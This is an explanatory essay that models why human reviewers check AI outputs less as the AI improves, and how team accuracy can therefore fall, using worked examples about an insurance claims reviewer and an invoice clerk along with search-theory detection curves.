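# Why team accuracy can fall as AI assistance becomes more accurate

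## The question and what must be measured to answer it

In many workplaces, an AI system now does a piece of work and a person reviews it before it goes out. *AI accuracy* is the share of the system's outputs that are right, and *team accuracy* is the share that are right after review. Economists and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have found reasons to doubt that a gain in AI accuracy brings a gain in team accuracy. The reviewer decides how carefully to check, and she has less reason to check carefully when the system seldom errs.

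Suppose an insurer's AI system reads claims and proposes a payment for each. It gets 100 of every 1,000 claims wrong, for example by proposing the wrong sum or paying for damage that the policy excludes. A reviewer spends four minutes checking each claim and catches 80% of the errors, so the insurer makes 20 wrong payments. Each wrong payment later takes her, on average, about 100 minutes of rework and explanation, so a check saves her an expected eight minutes (a 10% chance that the claim is wrong, times an 80% chance that she notices, times 100 minutes). The insurer then installs a better system, which gets only 40 of every 1,000 claims wrong. A check now saves her an expected 3.2 minutes, less than the four it takes, so she stops checking and the insurer makes 40 wrong payments instead of 20.

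The figures are invented, and the outcome depends on them. If the new system had got 10 claims wrong, the insurer would have made fewer wrong payments than before, even if nobody had checked its decisions.

### Terms, and an identity for team error

| Term | Meaning | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate, q | share of the AI's outputs that are wrong; AI accuracy is 1 − q | 10% | 4% |
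| Team error rate | share of final outputs that are wrong after review | 2% | 4% |
| Effort | time and attention the reviewer spends checking an output, measured by what it costs her | 4 minutes | none |
| Detection rate, d | chance that a check finds an error that is there | 80% | 80%, if she checked |
| Cost of a check, F | what one full check costs the reviewer | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Loss from a missed error, L | what the reviewer loses when a wrong output goes through, in the same units as F | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |

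The detection rate in the table is for a full check. A two-minute glance would find fewer errors. The *detection curve* gives the chance of finding an error for each amount of effort spent checking. If the reviewer fully checks a random half of the claims and accepts the rest unchecked, her overall chance of detecting an error is half of d, or 40%.

As long as checking creates no new errors, and the reviewer puts right whatever she finds, one line of arithmetic fixes the result:

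**team error rate = q × (1 − chance of detection)**

The team's error rate is 10% × 0.2, or 2%, with the old system and 4% × 1, or 4%, with the new one. A better AI lowers the first factor, but if it also leads the reviewer to spend less effort, it raises the second, and the product can rise or fall. The team does worse whenever the chance of a miss grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks, whatever the reviewer's reason for checking less. Here the AI's error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, so the chance of a miss could have risen from 20% to 50% without raising the team's error rate. The reviewer could have checked only five claims in every eight, and the insurer would still have made 20 wrong payments.

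Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same product for the errors that escape a worker's check of an AI draft, and he also assumes that every repaired draft is correct. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop that assumption. In their model, a worker who finds an error redoes the task and succeeds only as often as she would on her own. If the claims reviewer correctly settles nine in ten of the bad claims she catches, she fixes 72% of all bad claims instead of 80%, and the team error rate under the old system is 2.8%.

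Review can also turn right outputs into wrong ones, so the identity needs a second term, (1 − q) times the chance that this happens. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise their answer when an AI they knew to be 85% accurate disagreed with them. One group followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time. Errors of this kind end when the checking ends, which works against the fall in accuracy. If the claims reviewer used to alter wrongly a little over 2% of the 900 good claims, she was adding 20 errors, and these disappear when she stops checking.

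### Where the idea came from

Researchers first studied this question in operators of automated systems. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. For some, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low; for others, its reliability switched every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed these failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. This last result matters most for a theory of effort, because it shows that attention ran short only when other tasks competed for it.

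The usual name for this is complacency. As *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* sums up the definitions, a person monitors an automated system less than some norm requires, and failures follow. That norm is hard to apply to the claims reviewer, who meets her own norm by checking exactly as much as is in her interest. Engineers' models of monitoring had long treated attention as a similar tradeoff. In the models that *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reviews, how far people process a piece of information depends on its expected value and the effort of getting it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to attention in a flight simulation and calculates how often a person should look. The best rate was the same however reliable the automation was. The claims reviewer's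 best rate does change with reliability, so the result depends heavily on which penalties and losses a modeller includes.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) argues that a less accurate AI can be the better teammate. In the paper's model, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the problem herself, which takes effort, and she accepts when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. If she always solves correctly, a correct decision earns one unit, a mistake loses one, and her effort counts as a loss of half a unit, the threshold is 75%. Accuracy below the threshold doesn't help the team, because she solves those cases herself. An AI that gives up accuracy there to do better above the threshold can therefore help the team more. On hospital mortality data, a linear model retrained to maximize expected team utility lost 0.4 of a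 percentage point of accuracy and raised that utility from 0.694 to 0.760, although utility fell when the decisions were scored by their actual payoffs. The paper assumes that the person solves cases equally well however accurate the AI is, so its argument concerns where the AI's errors fall and doesn't address people making less effort as the AI improves.

Economists have modeled how human effort responds to AI quality. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua credits Athey and colleagues (2020) with the theory that the two may be substitutes. He models recruiters who stop using their own judgment on candidates about whom the AI seems sure. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), Bastani and Cachon (2025) showed that when an employer pays for accuracy, the payments needed to keep a rational worker trying grow in inverse proportion to the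 AI's error rate, so an AI with a tenth of the errors requires ten times the payment. The 2026 models of Huang and colleagues and of Lijo let the worker vary her effort continuously along a detection curve.

### Accuracy, output and value

Team accuracy is a rate per claim, so it does not measure how many claims the office processes. Suppose that opening and releasing a claim takes the reviewer one minute on top of the four-minute check. In 5,000 minutes she used to release 1,000 claims, 980 of them right. Without the checks she can release 5,000, if that many are waiting, and 4,800 will be right. The number of correct claims rises almost fivefold, while accuracy falls by two points and wrong payments rise from 20 to 200. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study a worker of limited capacity who must choose between putting more effort into each project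 and taking on more projects. They find that a larger AI system improves performance so long as the worker judges its capability correctly. Performance in their model means total output, so this finding does not settle whether any single project becomes more likely to succeed.

Value net of effort is a separate measure, and it can rise while team accuracy falls. Under the old system, the reviewer spent four minutes checking each claim and lost an expected two minutes to errors she missed. Under the new one, she spends no time checking and loses an expected four minutes to errors. She is two minutes per claim better off, but whether the insurer is also better off depends on what a wrong payment costs it.

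It is easy to confuse these measures when reporting time saved. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a financial brief, which contains two wrong figures. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst has saved more time. Lijo proposes reporting time saved alongside the change in the share of finished work that contains an error, as judged by an auditor who does not know which pieces had AI help.

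### Effort, skill and double-counting

A reviewer who chooses to stop checking can start again the next morning. Skill is lost more slowly, and after two years without working through a claim she may fail to spot the excluded damage however long she looks. Reduced effort moves her to a lower point on the detection curve, while lost skill lowers the whole curve. Dell'Acqua mentions loss of skill separately, as a possible result of delegating too much.

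Researchers can distinguish reduced effort from lost skill by making checking easier or raising the stakes of an error, then seeing whether detection recovers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. We would expect this if people were making less effort, since higher stakes would not restore a lost skill.

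Better AI can also lead to worse decisions when the person may be working as hard as ever. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who adds the AI's evidence to her own without allowing for the overlap between them. If the claims reviewer and the AI both rely on the same garage estimate, she counts it twice. A stronger AI gives her more evidence to count twice, which can lower her accuracy. In the model, this can happen to a worker who gives the AI's evidence full weight once she already holds more than half of that evidence. Showing her different evidence would help, but paying her to check harder would not.

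### What to measure in a real process

The first thing to measure is the AI's error rate, q, on the task in question, and a benchmark score is a poor substitute. Measuring q requires a careful audit of a random sample of the AI's outputs, drawn before review. If an audit of 500 claims finds 20 errors, the estimate of q is 4%, give or take about 1.7 points, which may be too imprecise to decide anything. If an audit finds no errors, the upper limit on q at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of outputs audited. Lijo calculates that 140 drafts without errors show only that the error rate is below 2.1%, and that it takes 352 to show that it is below 0.85%.

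**The time a check takes** should be measured separately. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft of it, if we use grading time as a stand-in for review time, as Lijo does. Faster AI writing doesn't reduce those 109 minutes as long as someone reviews everything. When work queues up, F is also larger than the review time itself, because each minute spent on one claim delays all the claims behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the value of reviewer time, and in its model reviewers spend less time on each draft as that value rises.

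To measure **the detection rate**, an organisation can plant known errors among the real outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the count should be read as an upper estimate. It helps to test more than one level of effort, such as one minute of review and four, because reviewers who cut back may well still do some checking. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or openly assume. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Such an average is a weak guide to a particular office. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing default judgments (rulings that a court enters when the defendant does not respond) accepted some of the AI's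 wrong advice but caught most of its mistakes, and people with AI generally did better than either alone.

Reviewers don't always catch the errors they are able to catch, so the effort they actually spend must be measured too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their experience, their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review and the words they wrote from 18.6 to 13.5. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Lower effort would produce that pattern, but so would better code, which gives reviewers less to object to. A log of comments or minutes is therefore hard to interpret without an audit of q over the same period.

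The last quantity is **the loss from a missed error**, which must be measured separately for the reviewer and the insurer. The reviewer loses something only if the error is traced to her. If the insurer traces one wrong payment in five, and she loses 500 minutes for each one traced, her average loss per missed error, L, is 100 minutes. The insurer loses the money on every wrong payment, whether or not it is traced.

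## Finding the AI accuracy at which checking stops

If a reviewer can choose only between a full check and none, F, L and d alone determine the AI error rate at which she stops checking. Suppose a clerk reviews invoices that an AI system has assigned to expense accounts. A full check takes her three minutes (F) and finds 90% of the errors (d = 0.9). Each error she misses takes her an hour to correct later (L = 60 minutes).

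### The threshold and the drop

When the clerk accepts an invoice unchecked, she expects to lose q × L. When she checks it, she spends F for certain and still loses L if the AI erred and she overlooked the error, so her expected cost is F + q(1 − d)L. The check is the cheaper choice when

**q × d × L > F**

The left side is what a check saves her on average. It shrinks as the AI improves, and it equals the cost of the check when the AI error rate reaches

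**stopping threshold = F/(dL)**

For the clerk this is 3/(0.9 × 60), or 5.6%, so she stops checking when AI accuracy passes 94.4%. She gains nothing by checking only every second invoice. She can't tell in advance which invoices are wrong, so if one check is worthwhile, they all are. The model of Huang and colleagues switches abruptly for the same reason. The worker's payoff in that model is a straight-line function of the share of tasks she hands to the AI, so her best share is none or all.

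Just before the clerk stops checking, the team error rate is F(1 − d)/(dL), or 0.56%. Just after, it is F/(dL), or 5.6%. The difference is F/L, or five percentage points, which doesn't depend on the detection rate d. At the threshold, the average time a check saves equals the time it takes. A check takes three minutes and catching an error saves 60, so the checks must catch an error in one invoice out of 20. A clerk with a lower detection rate stops checking earlier, while the AI's errors are still more common, but her checks also catch one error in every 20 invoices at that point.

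At the threshold, she expects to lose 3.33 minutes per invoice whether she checks or not, and this loss keeps falling as the AI improves. Accuracy therefore drops even though she has made no mistake about her own interest. Her employer bears other losses, so it may not be indifferent to whether she checks.

| AI error rate | What a check saves | Does she check? | Team error rate | Team accuracy |
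|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8 minutes | yes | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 5.4 minutes | yes | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| just above 5.56% | just over 3 minutes | yes | 0.56% | 99.44% |
| just below 5.56% | just under 3 minutes | no | 5.56% | 94.44% |
| 4% | 2.2 minutes | no | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| 2% | 1.1 minutes | no | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.56% | 0.3 minutes | no | 0.56% | 99.44% |
| 0.2% | 0.1 minutes | no | 0.2% | 99.8% |

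Once the clerk has stopped checking, every further improvement in the AI raises team accuracy by the same amount. But the team regains its earlier best only when the AI's own error rate falls to 0.56%, the lowest rate it reached together with the clerk. This requires a tenfold reduction in the AI's error rate, or in general a reduction by a factor of 1/(1 − d).

An upgrade lowers team accuracy if it moves the AI's error rate from above the threshold to below it and reduces the AI's errors by less than the same factor of 1/(1 − d). If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 6%, the clerk keeps checking and team error falls from 1% to 0.6%. If it falls from 10% to 2%, she stops checking and team error doubles from 1% to 2%. If it falls from 10% to 0.5%, she also stops checking, but team error halves from 1% to 0.5%.

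### What F, L and d each change

| | Stopping threshold | Drop in accuracy | AI error rate at which accuracy recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk as above | 5.6% | 5 points | 0.56% |
| Check takes 1.5 minutes | 2.8% | 2.5 points | 0.28% |
| Check takes 6 minutes | 11.1% | 10 points | 1.1% |
| Missed error costs 120 minutes | 2.8% | 2.5 points | 0.28% |
| Check finds 60% of errors | 8.3% | 5 points | 3.3% |
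| Check finds 99% of errors | 5.05% | 5 points | 0.05% |

F and L affect both the threshold and the size of the drop, but only through their ratio, so halving the time a check takes has the same effect as doubling the loss from a missed error. The detection rate affects the threshold but not the size of the drop. It also determines how much the AI must improve after checking stops before team accuracy recovers. The AI's error rate must fall by a factor of 2.5 if the clerk finds 60% of errors, and by a factor of 100 if the clerk finds 99%.

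An employer can therefore reduce the drop by making checks quicker, for instance by showing the relevant line of the invoice beside the AI's answer. Training the clerk to spot more errors keeps her checking until the AI is slightly more accurate, and fewer errors get through while she checks, but team accuracy falls just as much when she stops. The drop is also small wherever missing an error is far worse for the reviewer than doing a check. If it is a thousand times as bad, team accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point.

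Raising L can keep the clerk checking, but L has to grow as the AI becomes more accurate. At an AI error rate of 1%, she would have to lose 333 minutes for each missed error before checking was worth her time, and at 0.1%, more than 55 hours. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* describes a similar rise in cost when pay is tied to accuracy.

Lijo's model also includes the time a worker needs to correct an error she finds, so catching an error saves only the time a missed error would take up minus the time needed to correct it. If the clerk needs ten minutes to correct an invoice, catching an error saves her 50 minutes instead of 60. She then stops checking when the AI's error rate falls to 6.7%, and team accuracy drops by six percentage points.

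### Doing the work again instead of checking it

When the clerk reviews the AI's answers, the team's error rate depends on the AI's accuracy, because she misses a tenth of the AI's errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads fields from financial documents, assumes instead that a reviewed field has a fixed probability, r, of being wrong. Review is then worthwhile when the AI error rate is above r + F/L. With r at 0.5% and the clerk's costs, she stops checking when the AI error rate falls to 5.5%, and team error rises from 0.5% to 5.5%. Team accuracy again drops by F/L. If r + F/L is 100% or more, review is not worthwhile at any AI error rate.

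The two versions agree because in each the reviewer compares F with L times the accuracy that her work adds. She is indifferent when her work adds exactly F/L, so the team loses that much accuracy when she stops. This still holds if she sometimes spoils a right answer or fails to repair a wrong one, as long as the accuracy she adds is measured as a net gain.

A fixed r suits a reviewer who ignores the AI's answer and does the work afresh, as the person in the accept-or-solve model of Bansal and colleagues does when she doesn't accept. In the general form of that model, a right decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving costs λ in effort. If the AI is right with probability P, accepting is worth (1 + β)P − β on average. If she is right with probability a, solving is worth (1 + β)a − β − λ. She accepts when

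**P ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)**

Here λ corresponds to F, and 1 + β, the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong, corresponds to L. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, also let the reward for a right decision vary, and they obtain the same rule, that a person accepts the AI's answer once its accuracy exceeds her own minus the ratio of effort cost to stakes. They stress that this happens under full information, so a person who knows she would do better than the AI still defers to it if the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. The threshold for accepting equals her own accuracy only when the effort cost is zero.

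Suppose the clerk would need 12 minutes to classify an invoice from scratch and would get 97% right. If the AI is equally sure of every invoice, she accepts its answers once they are 77% accurate. Team accuracy then falls from 97% to 77% and recovers only when the AI reaches 97%. The drop is 20 points instead of five because redoing an invoice takes four times as long as checking it. If the three-minute check were available, she would not redo invoices at that point, because her combined loss from time and errors would be equivalent to 4.4 minutes per invoice if she checked and 13.8 if she started again. The larger drop is a risk for work that nobody can verify without redoing it.

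### Effort that comes in degrees

A reviewer who can choose any amount of effort may still stop checking abruptly as AI accuracy rises. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker whose output depends on the sum of her skill, her effort and the AI's help. In the relevant case, output rises by β for each unit of this sum until the task is complete, and each unit of effort has a disutility of γ, which is less than β. The AI either helps as intended or fails and contributes nothing, and the worker chooses her effort before knowing which.

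Suppose the worker has no skill to draw on and the AI does 60% of the task when it works. She has to supply the other 40% either way. Any effort beyond that is insurance, because it adds to output only if the AI fails, which happens with probability q. Each unit of insurance yields β if the AI fails and costs γ regardless, so it is worthwhile as long as q is above γ/β. Every unit has the same expected return, so she insures the whole 60% or none of it. Once q is below γ/β, her effort falls abruptly and, in the paper's words, "productivity drops immediately".

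With β at 1 and γ at 0.05, the threshold is a failure rate of 5%. When the AI fails more often than that, the task always gets done. When it fails slightly less often, the worker supplies only her 40%, so expected output is 95% of the task plus 5% of 40%, or 97%. The three points lost equal the cost of the effort she no longer makes (0.6 × 0.05) divided by the value of a completed task (1), which is again F/L. If effort cost nearly as much as it yields, say with γ at 0.95, a worker paired with an AI able to do the whole task would stop making the extra effort once the AI succeeded only 5% of the time, and output would fall from 100% to 5%.

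Aouad and colleagues measure output, which is the same as team accuracy only if a half-finished task counts as having a 50% chance of being right. Their result also depends on the worker being unable to see whether the AI has failed. If she can judge its work perfectly before choosing her effort, a more capable AI never lowers output. The result also depends on constant returns to checking. If a reviewer finds fewer errors with each further minute of checking, she may cut back gradually.

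### When the drop becomes a slope

Lijo tested for the switch with AI reviewers. A language model reviewed nine figures in a financial brief that another model had drafted, and could look up each figure in the companies' filings. It was told to count three minutes for each look-up and 600 for a missed error, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. It was also told the true error rate. In 96% of 120 reviews, it looked up either all the figures or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and from 10% upward it always checked everything. At 5%, where a full check counted as 27 minutes and skipping it as an expected loss of 30, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews. The reviewer followed times given in its instructions, so these results are weak evidence about people, who must work out their own.

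The split at 5% shows why even identical reviewers don't all stop checking together. Near the threshold, the choice hardly matters to the reviewer, so something as minor as a bad night's sleep could decide it. When the AI error rate is 6%, a clerk who skips her checks loses an average of 0.24 minutes per invoice, about 14 seconds, compared with a clerk who keeps checking. But she lets through ten times as many errors, 6% against 0.6%.

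Reviewers also differ in how long they take to check a case. If clerks' times are spread evenly between one and five minutes, their thresholds range from 1.9% to 9.3%, and the office as a whole has no single stopping point.

| AI error rate | Clerks still checking | Team error rate, mixed office | Team error rate, every check 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 8% | 83% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
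| 6% | 56% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 43% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| 4% | 29% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The mixed office's accuracy never drops as low as the uniform office's lowest point, but it begins to fall sooner, at an AI error rate of 9.3%, and keeps falling until the rate is about 5%. A manager would see the work get slightly worse with each release of a better system. Accuracy falls while clerks stop checking faster than the AI improves. Between 8% and 6%, the AI's errors shrink by a quarter while the chance that the office misses any given error doubles, from 25% to 50%. Between 4% and 2%, the AI's errors halve, but the chance of a miss rises only from 74% to 98% because most clerks have already stopped checking.

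Huang and colleagues show that arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can also lead one worker to keep checking and another to stop. At an AI error rate of 6%, the clerk who finds 90% of errors still checks, while a colleague who finds 80% stopped when the error rate fell below 6.25%. The clerk passes on 0.6% wrong invoices and the colleague 6%, and an observer would probably attribute the tenfold gap to diligence or talent.

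The tasks vary as well. According to the paper on financial documents, no single cutoff suits fields whose errors have different consequences. If the clerk loses 30 minutes to a missed error on a petty-cash receipt, 60 on an ordinary invoice and 600 on a tax filing, she stops checking them at AI error rates of 11.1%, 5.6% and 0.56%. When she stops, accuracy on the three falls by 10 points, five points and half a point. As the AI improves, she first stops checking the work that matters least to her, where the fall is largest, and her overall accuracy goes down in steps.

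The threshold changes even for one clerk doing one task, because F depends on what other work is waiting. In *Queue & AI*, a reviewer under congestion checks only drafts above a higher level of risk, and lets through drafts of low and middling risk that she would have checked on a quiet day. If a long queue raises F from three minutes to six, the clerk's threshold doubles to 11.1%. With an AI error rate of 8%, she would check everything in a slack week and nothing in a busy week at the end of the quarter.

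### When F or L is wrong

A manager who wants to predict the stopping point has to estimate F and L. The threshold is proportional to F and inversely proportional to L, so underestimating F by a third makes the predicted threshold a third too low, and so does overestimating L by half. Both mistakes are easy to make. Timing a check misses its tedium and the work it delays, so it gives too low a value for F. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, for example, people had five minutes for 30 images, and much of the burden of thinking about one image was the risk of not reaching others. The manager will overestimate L by counting losses that the clerk doesn't bear.

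The mistakes compound. If the manager assumes three minutes and 60 when the clerk's real figures are 4.5 and 40, he expects her to stop checking when the AI's error rate falls to 5.6%, but she stops at 12.5%. If the AI's error rate then falls from 14% to 10%, he predicts that team error will fall from 1.4% to 1%, but it rises to 10% because she has stopped checking.

If the clerk misjudges her own situation, the point at which she actually stops checking changes, as well as the forecast of it. If she thinks a check takes five minutes when it takes three, she stops when the AI's error rate falls to 9.3%, and accuracy drops by 8.3 points, since the size of the drop depends on her estimates. At an AI error rate of 8%, not checking also loses her 1.3 minutes per invoice, so showing her how long her checks really take should get her checking again. Mistakes in the other direction, such as overestimating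 L, keep her checking for longer than is worthwhile, which wastes her time but improves the team's accuracy.

Holstein and colleagues warn that effort and human accuracy are hard to observe, subjective, and vary by person and task. Honest estimates will therefore often be ranges. If F is between two and four minutes and L is between 30 and 120, the clerk's threshold could be from 1.9% to 14.8%. That range is too wide to tell whether a given upgrade will cross the threshold.

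The manager can narrow the band by observing when the clerk stops checking. If a clerk who finds 90% of errors stops when an audit puts the AI's error rate at 8%, and she knew that rate, then F/L must be about 7.2%, whatever F and L are individually. The manager can then expect team accuracy to have dropped by about 7.2 points, and to return to its earlier level when the AI's error rate reaches 0.8%.

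## Using the detection curve to tell whether accuracy will fall

The clerk in the last section either checked an invoice fully or not at all, but most reviewers can stop partway. A reviewer who can spend anywhere from two to ten minutes on a draft will usually stop somewhat earlier when the AI improves. Whether the team then makes more errors depends on what she would have found in the minutes she cut, which the detection curve shows.

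### Deriving the test

Let x be the number of minutes she spends checking one output, and d(x) the chance that she finds an error if there is one. The derivation makes five assumptions. She knows the AI's error rate, q. She chooses x before she starts and keeps checking for the full time even if she finds an error. Every minute of checking is an equal burden to her. A better AI makes errors less often, but the errors it still makes are as easy to find as before, and missing one does as much harm. Each further minute adds less to d(x) than the one before, so her best choice is between no check and the longest check possible.

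Her expected cost per output is x + q(1 − d(x))L. One more minute adds a minute to the first term and takes q × d′(x) × L off the second, where d′(x), the slope of the detection curve, is the chance that this particular minute turns up the error. She stops where the two are equal:

**q × d′(x) × L = 1**

A given minute can turn up the error only if the earlier minutes missed it. So d′(x) is the chance that the error is still hidden, 1 − d(x), times the chance that the next minute finds it if it is. That second chance is the *hazard rate*, h(x). Putting the product in place of d′(x) gives

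q × (1 − d(x)) × h(x) × L = 1

and q × (1 − d(x)) is the team error rate. Therefore

**team error rate = 1 / (h(x) × L)**

The AI's error rate now affects the team error rate only through the effort she chooses, and a better AI leads her to choose less. If the hazard rate rises with effort, cutting back lowers it, so still-hidden errors are harder to find per minute at the point where she stops, and the team error rate goes up. If the hazard rate is the same at every level of effort, the team error rate doesn't change. If the hazard rate falls with effort, cutting back raises it, and the team error rate goes down.

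The reviewer stops when another minute of looking is only just worth her time. If errors are hard to find at that point, many must remain for another minute to be worthwhile. The hazard rates also determine how much the team error rate changes. If the hazard rate is 20% a minute where she used to stop and 10% where she stops now, the team error rate has doubled.

An office can use planted errors to test whether a reviewer's hazard rate is constant, rising or falling. Suppose she finds 40 of 100 planted errors in the first two minutes, which leaves 60. If she finds 24 of those in the next two minutes, she has again found 40% of the remaining errors, and the hazard rate is constant. If she finds 30, it is rising, and if she finds 15, it is falling. In all three cases she finds fewer errors in the second two minutes than in the first, so diminishing returns alone do not show whether accuracy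 will rise or fall.

### Which kinds of checking have which shape

*Predicting Search Performance for Multiple Targets* (*Human Factors*, 1980) describes random search and systematic search as extremes. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, on finding a target in a workstation display for the Navy, models both in glances. If the display is divided into 20 regions, an observer who looks at a random region each time, with no memory of where she has looked, has a 5% chance of finding the target with every glance, so her hazard rate is constant. An observer who covers the regions one by one has a 5% chance with the first glance. If she still hasn't found the target, her chance is 10% with the eleventh glance and 100% with the last.

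A reviewer who rereads a draft looking for anything odd is doing something close to random search. If she instead checks each figure on a list, she is searching systematically, and her hazard rate rises because each figure she clears makes the remaining ones more likely to contain the error. More generally, if a check of finite length is sure to find the error, the hazard rate must climb steeply towards the end, since the chance that the error is still hidden has to reach zero.

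The Navy study also tested the two models on three people who looked for a single dark pixel above a horizon, in about 200 trials in total. The random model fitted one person well but not the other two. The systematic model, which allowed for people looking straight at the pixel and missing it, fitted all three. This is weak evidence about people who read documents, but it suggests that a rising hazard rate is not rare.

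When a reviewer can miss errors, she may finish a pass without finding the error and have to start again, which returns her hazard rate to its starting value. The clerk's single check in the last section was one such pass, and she could have made a second. Suppose each pass takes three minutes and finds 60% of the remaining errors, and L is 60. A first pass is worth making when the AI error rate is above 8.3%, and a second when it is above 20.8%. At an AI error rate of 25%, she makes two passes and the team error rate is 4%. At 20%, she makes one pass and the team error rate is 8%. At 10%, she still makes one pass and the team error rate is 4%. At 8%, she makes none and the team error rate is 8%. Team accuracy therefore rises and falls as the AI improves, until the AI error rate drops below 8.3%.

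The hazard rate falls when some errors are easy to find and others hard. The reviewer tends to find the easy ones early, so the longer she has found nothing, the more likely it is that any remaining error is hard. In the extreme case she cannot recognise some errors at all. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) uses a curve of this kind for soldiers looking for a target, who often fail to find it however long they look. The curve is P(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where P is the chance of ever finding the target and τ sets the speed. If a reviewer with this curve chooses her effort as above, the team error rate is q(1 − P) + τ/L. The first term shrinks as the AI improves, while the second stays fixed. With P at 80%, τ at five minutes and L at 590, the team error rate is 2.8% when the AI gets 10% wrong and 1.8% when it gets 5% wrong.

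Huang and colleagues use a falling hazard rate in their main numerical examples, where d = 1 − 1/(1 + αs) for effort s, up to a rescaling of α. If the reviewer repairs everything she finds and her cost of effort is proportional to s, the condition above gives a team error rate of √(q/(αL)), so cutting the AI's errors to a quarter halves the errors in the finished work. The quality losses they report have other causes, mainly workers who stop doing the task themselves and hand it to the AI unchecked.

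The test has to be run separately for each reviewer, because a pooled curve can mislead. The 2019 search paper reports that the fastest of 42 observers searched 75% to 85% faster than the average performer, depending on the images. When fast and slow observers are pooled into one curve, the hazard rate falls over time even if each person's is constant, because the slow ones account for more and more of the targets not yet found. A manager who plants errors across a whole department and plots one curve could therefore conclude that a better AI will raise accuracy when it will leave each reviewer's error rate unchanged.

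Effort must also be measured by its burden on the reviewer, which is proportional to minutes only if every minute is equally burdensome. Huang and colleagues assume that verification becomes more burdensome as it gets deeper, since the early part catches what is salient and the later part means recomputing the result or asking a specialist. The hazard rate per unit of burden is the hazard rate per minute divided by the burden of the next minute. If a reviewer finds errors at a constant rate but gets tired, her hazard rate per unit of burden falls, so a better AI raises accuracy. If instead most of the burden comes at the start, from opening the files and getting oriented, that hazard rate rises.

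### Constant hazard: accuracy stays flat

Lijo builds his model on the case of a constant hazard rate, which he takes from the search theory that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the worker takes κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance that she finds it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error she finds takes R minutes to repair, and one she misses loses c minutes later, so L is c − R. The hazard rate is 1/κ, so the formula for the team error rate gives κ/(c − R), which he calls q†. This is also the stopping threshold, because at an AI error rate of q† the unchecked draft is already as good as a checked one.

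His Proposition 2 puts the results together. The worker checks for

**V = κ × ln(q/q†) minutes**

when q is above q†, and not at all when it is below. The team error rate is the smaller of q and q†. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI errs in 10% of drafts, she checks each for 12.3 minutes. If it errs in 5%, she checks for 8.9 minutes, and in 2%, for 4.3 minutes. In every case 0.85% of the finished drafts are wrong. Each halving of the AI's error rate saves her about three and a half minutes, a tenfold cut saves 11.5, and the person who receives the drafts notices no improvement in the error rate until the AI is right more than 99.15% of the time.

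In this regime, the team's accuracy depends on κ and on the stakes. If having sources beside each figure let the worker find errors in half the time, κ would be 2.5 minutes and the team error rate would halve to 0.42%. She wouldn't always finish sooner, though. At an AI error rate of 1.5%, she would check for 3.2 minutes instead of 2.9, because faster checking makes it worthwhile to check more. Lijo lists the flat error rate among his model's untested predictions.

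He also examines two curves whose hazard rate isn't constant, both from the Weibull family, which statisticians use for waiting times. In one, the hazard rate grows in proportion to time, and in the other it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time. He reports that the error rate then drifts as the AI improves. The table gives the size of this drift, calculated from his costs and the condition derived above. All three curves, including the one with a constant hazard rate, find 63% of errors within five minutes.

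| AI error rate | Falling hazard: team error (check time) | Constant hazard: team error (check time) | Rising hazard: team error (check time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1% (17.1 min) | 0.85% (15.8 min) | 0.20% (10.7 min) |
| 10% | 2.4% (10.1 min) | 0.85% (12.3 min) | 0.22% (9.8 min) |
| 5% | 1.8% (5.4 min) | 0.85% (8.9 min) | 0.24% (8.7 min) |
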